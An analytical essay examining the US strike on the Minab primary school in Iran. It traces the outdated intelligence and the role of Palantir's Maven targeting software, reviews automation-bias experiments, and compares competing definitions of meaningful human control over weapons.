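In Minab the proposed target was a building, and the information about it was wrong long before any software processed it. Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School during Saturday morning lessons on the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. Sources differ on the death toll. The latest breakdown, in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), adds up to 156 people: 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. UN investigators took the same total from the local prosecutor, according to Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. Iranian state media had earlier reported 168 dead. These figures come from Iranian authorities, and there has been no final accounting, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite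 possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

The school building had once been part of a base run by the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), a fence went up between it and the base, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with intelligence on foreign forces, still listed the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command (Centcom), the US headquarters for the Middle East, reportedly took the coordinates from that listing without checking it against current imagery.

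Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) explains that the analyst used a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The US military therefore had evidence that should have raised doubt, but the people choosing targets seven years later would have had to know where to look for it.

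They also had a more general warning. Three sources told CNN in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts telling users to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials repeatedly bypassed them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds, citing the same CNN report, that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began. Such an alert would have told users that nobody had recently confirmed the building was a base, though not that it was a school.

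The steps from there to the launch are less clear. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, draws on former military officials to describe the usual practice for fixed sites. Centcom keeps a target list that the United States has built up over decades, and military lawyers review it. In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, reviewers look at each target again. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel to detect changes. Nobody has established publicly whether anyone asked for this in Minab. Reviewers who saw a current photograph but no older one would have had little reason to doubt the label.

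Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that staff entered the site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System. Maven, Palantir's targeting and command software, combines more than 150 data inputs. The site was among the recommended targets for the first day and then passed the later stages of approval. No public account names the commander who approved it or lists what that commander saw.

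The Pentagon also has civilian-harm teams, which map the civilian surroundings of a target, estimate who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways to attack. Their review was not mandatory but had become routine. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by about 90 per cent, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders chose not to involve them. The officials don't know whether a review would have caught the mistake.

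| Possible check | Evidence it would rest on | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the DIA record | New imagery and reports | The old military label stayed |
| Analyst's observation, 2019 | Visible changes to the site | The note never reached the main database |
| Alerts about old intelligence | Age of the record | Officials bypassed them |
| Last review before the strike | Recent imagery, ideally beside older images | Unknown |
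| Legal review | The target file, including the DIA label | Could not expose an error in the label itself |
| Civilian-harm review | Map of civilians and civilian buildings nearby | Did not take place |

The target may have passed several reviews, but the ones that approved it seem to have relied on the same DIA label. Just Security argues that the lawyers' review would not have caught the error if it started from the agency's classification. If so, the repeated approvals added no evidence, like the database searches before the Belgrade embassy bombing. The analyst's note was an independent check, but nobody connected it to the target.

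### Whether AI was to blame

Albergotti's sources blame human analysts, who they say missed a change in satellite imagery and either failed to find or didn't record public information about a school. They say US military AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas this one had probably been on a list for years. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than human-led systems. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* describes later tests in which AI models often marked the school as a target in satellite photographs, which counts against that argument.

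The Los Angeles Times' sources also accept that the underlying data was wrong, but they say some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why the staff expected this. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but much of that work took minutes with Maven. The White House had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, according to Völkerrechtsblog, nearly 2,000 in the first four days.

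A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and much of the preparation came earlier, so the time to check each target was not limited to 86 seconds. But the planners still had to fit a lot of checking in before the war began, and the officials say that the order for such a large opening attack left less time to finalise targets.

Both accounts can be true, because they explain different failures. People created the wrong label. The speed of the work and misplaced trust in the software help to explain why nobody removed it. Nobody has proved that a slower process would have caught the mistake, and the Belgrade mistake happened without any such software. AI made a difference in Minab only if, without Maven, someone would have used the extra hours to compare the old and new photographs.

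The reports also differ on warnings. CNN's sources say officials ignored alerts, while the Los Angeles Times' sources say staff were counting on the software to alert them. If both reports concern the same software, some people apparently relied on alerts that others ignored. If they concern different software, staff may have assumed the record was sound because Maven raised no alert. Automation bias also includes this second mistake, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

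Palantir denies that its software was at fault, and told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence. Two people who know its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says. Another person said that after the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it has already caught some. So an automated check was technically possible within months, which raises the question of why no one had requested one before a war with more than 1,000 targets on its first day.

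### An investigation without published findings

Reuters first reported in early March that US investigators thought their own forces were probably responsible for the strike. Hegseth then announced a command investigation led by a general from outside Centcom (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026) and promised to share the truth "when we have it". In testimony to the House of Representatives in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, linked the impact to a US attack.

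Accounts of the investigation's progress conflict. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but CNN reported in July that the Pentagon had delayed a review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In September officials told the Los Angeles Times that the full investigation had been nearly complete for several months. They attributed the strike to many small decisions rather than one catastrophic one. By 27 November the Pentagon had not published its conclusions, and no disciplinary action is publicly known.

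Many small failures may well explain the strike, but that explanation makes it harder to hold any one person responsible. The analyst who wrote the 2019 note did part of the job. The officer who took the coordinates from the DIA could claim to have relied on the agency, and the lawyer could claim to have relied on the file. Just Security suggests a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law if investigators can tie the failure to update the data to a particular service member. To do that, investigators would need the records of who saw the alerts and who decided to bypass them.

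Relatives of the dead are seeking compensation from the United States in a civil case. The first hearing took place in Tehran in late November.

In September, without a reply from Washington, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the school was the intended point of impact, which ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the base next door. It also found no evidence of military use. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission considered that the failure to update the targeting data and verify the building went beyond negligence, and that it had reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

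The mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which is hard to reconcile with the leaked US accounts. If planners were following a person, they must have had fairly recent information about the place, and the strike is harder to explain by an old database label alone. They would also have had to verify both the commander's presence and the use of the building. The unpublished investigation should show whether anyone had this intelligence and how old it was.

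### Whether verification was feasible

Lawyers agree more about the duty to verify than about whether the strike was a crime. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the reported findings showed a violation of the laws of war, not a blameless mistake, because the military clearly had not taken all feasible precautions. Amnesty International, which examined more than 30 satellite images, takes the view that relying on outdated intelligence would breach the duty to verify, according to JURIST's *Rights group demands accountability for US strike on Iran school* (2026). On the criminal question, Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the UN mission's reasoning, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case.

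Just Security argues that checking the target was feasible because it was a building, which could not move, and the United States could observe it freely from above. The military therefore had none of the usual excuses, such as a target about to escape or an area that it couldn't see into. Milanovic's point that journalists identified the school from open sources supports this argument, since those sources were not obscure. Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses, and *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, by Stewart and Ali, cites archived copies of the school's website. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

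Centcom could have given its targets a first check without the journalists' hindsight. The journalists knew which building to look up, while Centcom had a list of more than 1,000 targets and no particular reason to pick out this one. But the alerts that CNN's sources describe would have narrowed the search, because they singled out records that needed a fresh look. Even without the alerts, spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would have taken 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. Ten minutes is enough for a first look at current imagery and an internet search, though some sites would have needed far longer.

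The timetable is a weaker excuse here than in a battle, because the United States and Israel started the war and had some choice over the date and how many targets to hit on the first day. The strongest military argument for haste was surprise, because the planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That may justify striking a missile site at once, even on little evidence, but it does little to justify including a building whose record was more than a decade old when the planners could have struck it a day later or left it out.

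Völkerrechtsblog argues more broadly that commanders must verify the reliability of the AI system as well as the target. In Minab this would have meant asking whether Maven checked the age of its data. The requirement is sensible as long as commanders still look for evidence about the building, because even a perfectly reliable system that displayed the DIA's label correctly would have shown the school as a base.

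The sources also disagree about how many missiles struck and how far apart, which bears on the duty to cancel an attack. The Los Angeles Times reports two missiles. Just Security reports three in rapid succession, but also describes the principal moving the children to a prayer room and calling parents after the first impact, before a second missile hit that room. A photo caption in the Fox News report puts two strikes about 40 minutes apart, while a munitions expert told Reuters that the images suggested simultaneous or nearly simultaneous hits. If the missiles arrived seconds apart, nobody could have learned anything from the first in time to stop the second, but if 40 minutes passed, someone may have had time to look at the damage and see children in the yard, and investigators would need to find out whether anyone did.

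## Whether a person can check a machine in the time given

The duty to verify a target assumes that people can find a machine's mistakes when they look for them. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied this ability in research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. This bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong output even though other available information contradicts it. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alert, as may have happened with the outdated record of the Minab school. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's output when it is right.

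### The flight simulator experiments

Much of this research goes back to an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarises it. Eighty students flew a basic flight simulator, steering while they watched gauges and a map. Half also had a computer that announced when something needed a response. The researchers told all the students that the gauges were always right, and warned those with the computer that it was not always right.

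The computer failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong prompt on six occasions. Students who had the computer missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 per cent of them. Those with the computer also followed 65 per cent of the wrong prompts, although the gauges on the same screen contradicted the prompts.

The computer still improved performance overall. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on this research, gives an average of about 89 correct responses per 100 events with the computer and 84 without it. The students underestimated the computer, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Evidently, people can doubt a machine in general and still not check a particular prompt.

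Professional pilots did something similar in simulated flights. When a false message reported an engine fire, nearly all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards the same pilots wrote that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### Experiments on military judgements

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had to identify ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They changed it 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the probability of a change was about 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those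 who knew most. A little knowledge of AI may therefore make people more suggestible than none, although some of the changes corrected wrong answers.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough to find the right answer. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent, counting rounds in which the advice was right. In only the rounds with wrong advice, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

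The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because, judging by the number of rounds, it seems to include many in which the advice matched the person's first answer, so the person had nothing to change.

The result is encouraging for military training, but it doesn't prove that training made the difference. The cadets took the test three years after the public did and were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent right in practice against the public's 52 per cent. The test also couldn't measure errors of omission, the kind that matters most when a system fails to flag an old record.

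In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found far more deference in a simulated drone mission. In their first experiment, 135 participants saw a rapid series of images, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to remember which symbol one of the images had carried. A robot told them that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, but it agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed 58 per cent of their identifications, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent.

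One likely reason for the difference between 8 and 58 per cent is that the cadets could compare each aircraft with a guide, while the drone participants had only their memory. Skitka's students had reliable gauges in view but were busy steering. An officer who approves targets from a summary, with other work waiting, probably resembles the students and the drone participants more than the cadets.

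Advice also influences judgements that have no agreed right answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months and then chose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. Thirty changed their choice when the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing more civilians. Of those 30, 28 changed it again when the adviser recommended sparing civilians. The robot and the human had almost the same effect, so the cadets were open to advice in general, not especially to advice from machines. Commanders make a similar judgement when they weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

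### What makes people check

Telling people to check a computer's prompts does little to reduce their errors. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students used the simulator alone or in pairs after one of three kinds of training. Students who heard that they could verify the prompts followed an average of 3.8 out of six wrong ones. Those who heard that they must verify them followed 3.3, which was not a statistically significant improvement. Those who also learned about automation bias and the two kinds of error it causes followed 2.6. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed. Adding a second crew member or the word "Verify" to each prompt reduced neither kind of error, which suggests that procedures relying on two signatures or an on-screen reminder may not work well.

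The experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* also found that a warning helped, in this case for non-experts doing a simulated medical task. But Alberdi et al. (2009) caution that training and new procedures do not address every cause of apparent over-reliance.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that imposing accountability on pilots in a simulator made no significant difference to the pilots' performance. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, perhaps because they were more careful to begin with. Holding people accountable may therefore prevent fewer mistakes than lawyers tend to assume.

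Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, write that explanations of a machine's output can make misplaced trust more likely when they are simplistic or mentally demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs prompted users to question the output and check it independently.

Another remedy is to show the machine's output only after the person has judged. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with people judging defendants in simulated cases. Wrong AI support reduced accuracy more when participants saw it before making their own judgement. But Holbrook's participants also judged first, and they still gave way to the robot most times it disagreed.

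Never showing people the AI's answer may work better. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions, 76 of which the AI got wrong. They adopted its suggestion 77 per cent of the time when it was right and 61 per cent when it was wrong. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answer didn't show the same over-reliance. In targeting, this would mean asking an analyst what a building is used for now, rather than whether they agree that it is a headquarters.

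### A thousand targets in a day

Such a question takes longer to answer than a request for approval. Suppose a headquarters has to review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly the number US forces hit on the first day of the war against Iran.

| Time per target | Person-hours | Reviewers at every moment | Eight-hour shifts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 0.2 | fewer than 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 7 | 21 |
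| 30 minutes | 500 | 21 | 63 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 83 | 250 |

One person could review all 1,000 targets in one shift at 20 seconds each. Officers described spending that long on each of Lavender's targets, but Kahn and colleagues think that account was probably wrong. At half an hour each, the headquarters needs about 21 reviewers working at all times, or 63 people on eight-hour shifts, assuming that the targets arrive evenly and nobody takes a break. If half the targets arrive within four hours, it needs about 63 reviewers working during those hours.

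Militaries often adopt these systems to save staff. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army corps in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. Reviewing 1,000 targets a day for half an hour each would take three times as many people as the team of 20. Careful checks could therefore cancel out part of the saving.

More staff would not solve the attention problem. If one target in 100 is wrong, a reviewer who handles 16 in a shift will see a wrong one about once every six shifts. After a week of correct targets, a reviewer will find it hard to examine the next one as if it might be wrong.

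### Patriot and Petrov

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Horowitz and Kahn describe the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An error in the automated system set it off, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it worse.

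On 26 September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that the system was new. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches either, although it might not yet have been able to detect them. The satellites had probably picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

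Petrov had some advantages that the Patriot crew lacked. His idea of what an attack would look like did not come from the satellites, so he could use it to check their warning, though imperfectly. His job was to report, not to fire, whereas the Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming at them and that waiting could kill them. Petrov is also famous because he was right, and the same reasoning would have looked like negligence if the five missiles had been real.

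A general habit of distrusting machines would not have prevented a third disaster. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### When the machine is more accurate

The *Vincennes* case supports a broader objection to human checks. If a machine is more accurate than the person reviewing it, the person's corrections may do more harm than good. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes a philosophical version of this objection called AI preemptionism. It holds that a reliable system's verdict should replace the user's own reasons rather than add to them, because mixing in a less reliable judgement only lowers accuracy.

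The objection can be put as a formula. Let *p* be the share of the machine's outputs that are right, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, and *r* the share of right outputs that the reviewer also rejects. The review lowers the total number of errors only if

(1 − *p*) × *c* > *p* × *r*

If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, review reduces the total number of errors only if *c*, the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, is more than 19 times *r*, the share of right outputs the reviewer rejects. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the mistakes therefore adds more errors than they remove if they reject more than about 3 per cent of the right outputs. At 99 per cent accuracy, *c* must be more than 99 times *r*. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems, so *c* may fall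 as the condition becomes harder to meet.

People working with an AI sometimes do at least as well as the AI alone, though. In the legal task studied in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant outperformed unassisted people on every requirement, but people who used the assistant matched or outperformed it on most requirements. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but accepted some.

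The formula also counts every error equally, which the law of targeting does not. Suppose the machine proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrongly, and a reviewer rejects 60 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. The review stops 30 wrongful attacks and 95 lawful ones. This increases the number of errors from 50 to 115, but nobody can undo an attack on a family's home, whereas most of the lawful targets the reviewer rejected can be reviewed again.

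An average error rate can also hide clusters of mistakes. Ten errors in 1,000 targets may have ten separate causes, or they may all come from one outdated map of one district. A reviewer who knows the district could catch all ten, while the machine would repeat the mistake every time it used the map. But reviewers can lose this advantage by working with the machine. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they stopped using it. It would therefore be wise to have some analysts work without the system.

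Accuracy figures also apply only to conditions like those of the test. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, warns that the behaviour of trained systems cannot be reliably predicted outside their training conditions. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* recommends full automation for rigid tasks in which failure is unlikely, and contrasts these with decisions in changing environments.

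Lange argues that people should defer to a proven system by default but reconsider if the question is outside the domain in which the system was validated, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the system probably did not consider some of the user's evidence. This is a sensible checklist for a reviewer, but a person with 20 seconds is unlikely to notice any of these conditions.

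Some legal judgements have no agreed correct answer, so no one can measure how accurately a machine makes them. A score can estimate whether a building is a headquarters, but whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive depends on the attack's value to the wider plan, and reasonable commanders disagree about such cases. The objection is therefore strong when the task is to recognise an incoming missile, but much weaker when someone must decide whether to bomb an occupied building.

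### Who answers for the pace

Witnesses told a US congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon or the arms industry. The commission cannot pass legislation, and some of the witnesses' organisations campaign on the issue, but the experiments support their claim about human approval.

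Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough time and capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Approval can therefore fall short, because a button lets an officer intervene but does not help the officer see what is in the building or provide the time to find out.

An operator who has 20 seconds can't reasonably have a duty to do a half-hour review. But anyone at headquarters who chose that limit has to justify it, as with the Australian officer's 90 seconds. Choices about staffing and training also have to be justified, because they too determine what is feasible for an operator under Article 57. A planner who schedules 1,000 targets a day and assigns two reviewers has allowed less than three minutes for each target, even if the written procedure requires a full examination.

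Planners can hardly claim that automation bias is unforeseeable. By October 2024 nearly 60 states had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce it, and the EU's AI Act also mentions it. Kahn and colleagues argue that if procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the over-reliance results from senior organisational decisions rather than the operator's own bias. That supports holding the state and its planners to their duty of precaution, but it is not enough to establish a commander's criminal liability.

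The operator still has a duty to use whatever time there is. An operator who could not check a target should tell their superiors and ask for more time. One who sees evidence that contradicts the machine should not approve the attack until someone has resolved the discrepancy. Superiors can test whether their reviewers have enough time by slipping known errors into the list of targets during an exercise, much as Skitka did with the students' prompts. If the reviewers miss most of the errors, the headquarters needs more reviewers, better training or fewer targets a day.

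## What meaningful human control means

"Meaningful human control" is a proposed requirement that people keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough influence over it, to answer for its use. It would require more than the control held by an officer who approves a target every 90 seconds, even though no strike happens without that officer's approval. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) finds that the phrase has no universally accepted definition and is not yet part of international humanitarian law. The proposed definitions disagree about ordinary military situations, so a government that endorses the phrase has not yet committed itself to much.

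### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) compared a minister's promise to parliament, that weapons would always operate under human control, with a doctrine note from the Ministry of Defence. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. The ministry thought that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be a small technical step, and entirely legal if its controlling system properly assessed the rules of war. Because a person always sets a weapon's task and limits, the minister could have kept the promise even if the aircraft fired on its own. The group added "meaningful" to close this loophole.

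Article 36 (2016) later reduced the idea to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer gives the signal, without understanding the situation, does not have control in any substantial sense. The group left it to states to negotiate how much control is enough, and did not intend the word "meaningful" to settle that question.

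The original phrase was "meaningful human control over individual attacks", but people soon dropped the last three words. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), points out that the shorter phrase could refer to control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. A person can have one of these kinds of control without another. For example, a commander who sends out a weapon for a month and can recall it at any time has some control over the system, but may know nothing about any attack it makes.

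### The main definitions

Article 36's first version has three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and the reason for proposing any specific object as a target. A person must start the attack with a positive act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The 2016 paper adds that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that someone may need to be able to stop a weapon that operates for a long time.

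Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from the way soldiers, pilots and sailors already use weapons. They concluded that meaningful human control has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. Operators have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
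3. The design and testing of the weapon, and the training of its operators, ensure effective control over its use.

Under this definition, no one person needs to know everything about an attack. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may rely on the people who selected it, but not blindly, and each person is responsible for their own part.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. The adapted theory gives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

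Tracking means that the system demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many layers of software lie between the person and the effect. The test is whether the system would respond correctly if the facts were different, for example whether it would detect children at the target and change its behaviour as its users' reasons require. A system can give right answers and still fail this test. One image classifier separated wolves from huskies without error, but researchers found that it was relying on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Targeting software that treats frequent changes of phone as a sign of being a fighter has the same weakness.

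Tracing means that at least one person who helped to design or use the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Control can fail without anyone meaning harm if no single person meets both conditions. For example, programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

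On this account, nobody has to decide shortly before each strike, and the reasons the system tracks may be those of a designer or a legislator. But Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, which sets out the ICRC's thinking, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control during use.

The ICRC proposes limits on weapons rather than a definition of control. In 2021 it asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations of use, together with effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. The 2021 position mentioned restricting use to places without civilians or civilian objects only as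 an example of a limit on situations, whereas the ICRC (2026) presents the absence of civilians as the limit itself.

In *Command Responsibility*, Miller (2021) derives the standard from a commander's existing duties to prevent, report and punish violations by subordinates. Miller, a US Army lawyer, points out that commanders have never controlled each pull of a trigger. The law judges them on how they control the operation as a whole. Designers would therefore have to ensure that commanders can understand the weapon's capabilities and limitations and explain them to their forces, restrict at least the time and space in which it operates, and investigate effectively why it did something unexpected.

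### Control, judgement, supervision, approval and responsibility

Control is the ability to make events follow one's decisions. People often confuse it with judgement, supervision, approval or responsibility in debates, but a person can have any of these without control. The legal officer in the Australian scenario exercises judgement about the strike but can only advise. A sailor who watches an automatic gun supervises it but may have no time to prevent a particular shot. Someone who presses a button in response to a signal approves every attack without making any decision. A commander may have to take responsibility for a strike they could not influence, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that such blame may be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

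The US delegation at the UN talks has objected that the term "meaningful human control" "obscures rather than clarifies" the real challenges. US policy refers instead to appropriate levels of human judgement.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a clearer distinction between approval and supervision. A person's involvement is constitutive if the process cannot produce a decision without them. It is corrective if the process runs by default and the person can only prevent, change or override the result. A screen that asks for approval (constitutive) may look almost identical to one that offers a 30-second veto (corrective), and an influential scale of automation places the two at adjacent levels, five and six.

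A compulsory sign-off is "constitutive" because the process requires it, even if the person approves outputs by routine. The label therefore doesn't show that the person thinks about what they approve. Baum and Laux treat oversight as a separate, corrective role that requires preparation and a real capacity to intervene. Someone who has to approve every output is part of the process and poorly placed to criticise it. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at a higher level, who could look for patterns that no single approval reveals, such as a whole work shift without a rejection.

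They also ask whether a person could have reached the same judgement without the system. Petrov could, at least roughly, because his idea of a nuclear first strike did not come from the satellites. An analyst who has spent a year viewing a city through software that colours buildings by how suspicious it rates them may no longer be able to, even when overruling the software. Both have the same opportunity to object, but only Petrov's judgement draws on anything independent of the system.

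### Four cases

The table applies each definition to four cases. In the first, a person in a closed room presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light turns green. In the second, a warship's crew supervises a missile defence system like the Phalanx in automatic mode, with no civilian traffic nearby. In the third, a user releases a loitering munition, which circles over an area for an hour looking for a target and attacks the first vehicle that matches its profile of a tank. The fourth is the case of the Australian officer with 90 seconds and a score of 0.94.

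| Definition | Green light | Ship's missile defence | Munition for an hour | 90-second officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | No | Yes, if the engagement is one attack | Only against an objective that a person has assessed | Probably not |
| Horowitz and Scharre | No | Yes | Yes, with enough information at launch | Depends on knowledge and training |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Possibly, through someone else | Yes | Only in simple surroundings | Probably not |
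| ICRC's limits | Not covered | Yes | Only away from civilians and with a means of stopping it | Not covered |
| Miller | Not covered | Yes | Yes, if limits on time and area are enough | Not covered |

Campaigners and analysts use the button-presser as the standard example of control that isn't meaningful, yet only two of the five definitions clearly exclude this case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person who presses a button by reflex is not in control. But their conditions apply to the whole system, which could still be under meaningful control if the light tracked the right reasons and an officer elsewhere understood the arrangement and accepted responsibility for it. The ICRC's limits and Miller's test apply only to autonomous weapons, so neither covers a weapon that waits for a person to press the button each time, even if that person contributes nothing useful.

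All five accept the ship's missile defence because the targets are military by nature, civilians are absent, and the crew knows how the system behaves and can turn it off. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with supervised defences of this kind for ships, vehicles or bases. These defences have been in service for decades without much dispute about their legality. Article 36 has to treat a salvo of incoming missiles as one attack, which is consistent with its view that an attack may include several target objects.

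In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaign group, proposed a stricter standard. It called for full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target, and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. The ship's crew would have trouble meeting this standard, because with seconds to react they could not deliberate on each missile.

The definitions split more evenly over the loitering munition. Article 36 argues that a machine may not set its own military objective, so the user must have assessed a specific one, such as a tank column that a patrol has just reported, and not merely hope that a tank will appear. Horowitz and Scharre would ask whether the user knew enough at launch to be sure of acting lawfully. Unlike the ICRC, they don't insist on a way to call the munition back.

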